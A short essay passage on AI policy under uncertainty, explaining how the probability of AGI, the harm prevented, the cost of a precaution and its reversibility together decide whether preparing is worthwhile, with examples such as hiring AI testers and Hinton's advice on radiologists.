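Some precautions can be justified without settling whether the probability of AGI is 12% or 35%. A precaution is worth taking if the chance that it will be needed, multiplied by the harm it would prevent, is greater than its cost. If preparing for AGI costs one unit and would prevent twenty units of harm, it is worthwhile at any probability above 5%, so people who believe either figure should do it. If it would prevent only four units, it is worthwhile only above 25%, and their disagreement matters.

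The consequences of being wrong affect how likely AGI must be before preparing for it is worthwhile, but not how likely it is. People often confuse the two, arguing that AGI must be likely because being caught unprepared would be disastrous, or that it must be unlikely because preparing would be expensive and embarrassing.

Sarma and colleagues describe the consequences of preparing for AGI and of failing to prepare. If AGI comes in the early 2030s and governments have done nothing, dangerous systems may be in use without safeguards. If governments prepare and it comes in 2050, they will still have gained experts and useful ways of testing AI. But hasty rules can favour large companies that can afford lawyers, and can discourage research without anyone knowing what was missed. These losses are easy to overlook because they are spread across many people. And if people can invoke a catastrophe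 of unlimited size, they can justify any expense.

They recommend starting with measures that are useful no matter when AGI arrives, such as training officials to evaluate AI models. They also recommend tying stricter safety rules to dangerous abilities that a model has shown. Support for displaced workers can wait for signs of displacement, if the offices and money to deliver it already exist.

How likely AGI must be to justify a decision also depends on whether the decision can be reversed. A government that hires fifty people to test AI models can give them other work in 2035 if little has happened. A country that had stopped training radiologists in 2016, as Hinton advised, would have needed about a decade to replace them. So a 12% chance of AGI by 2036 can be enough to justify hiring the testers, while a 35% chance is still too low to justify closing medical schools.
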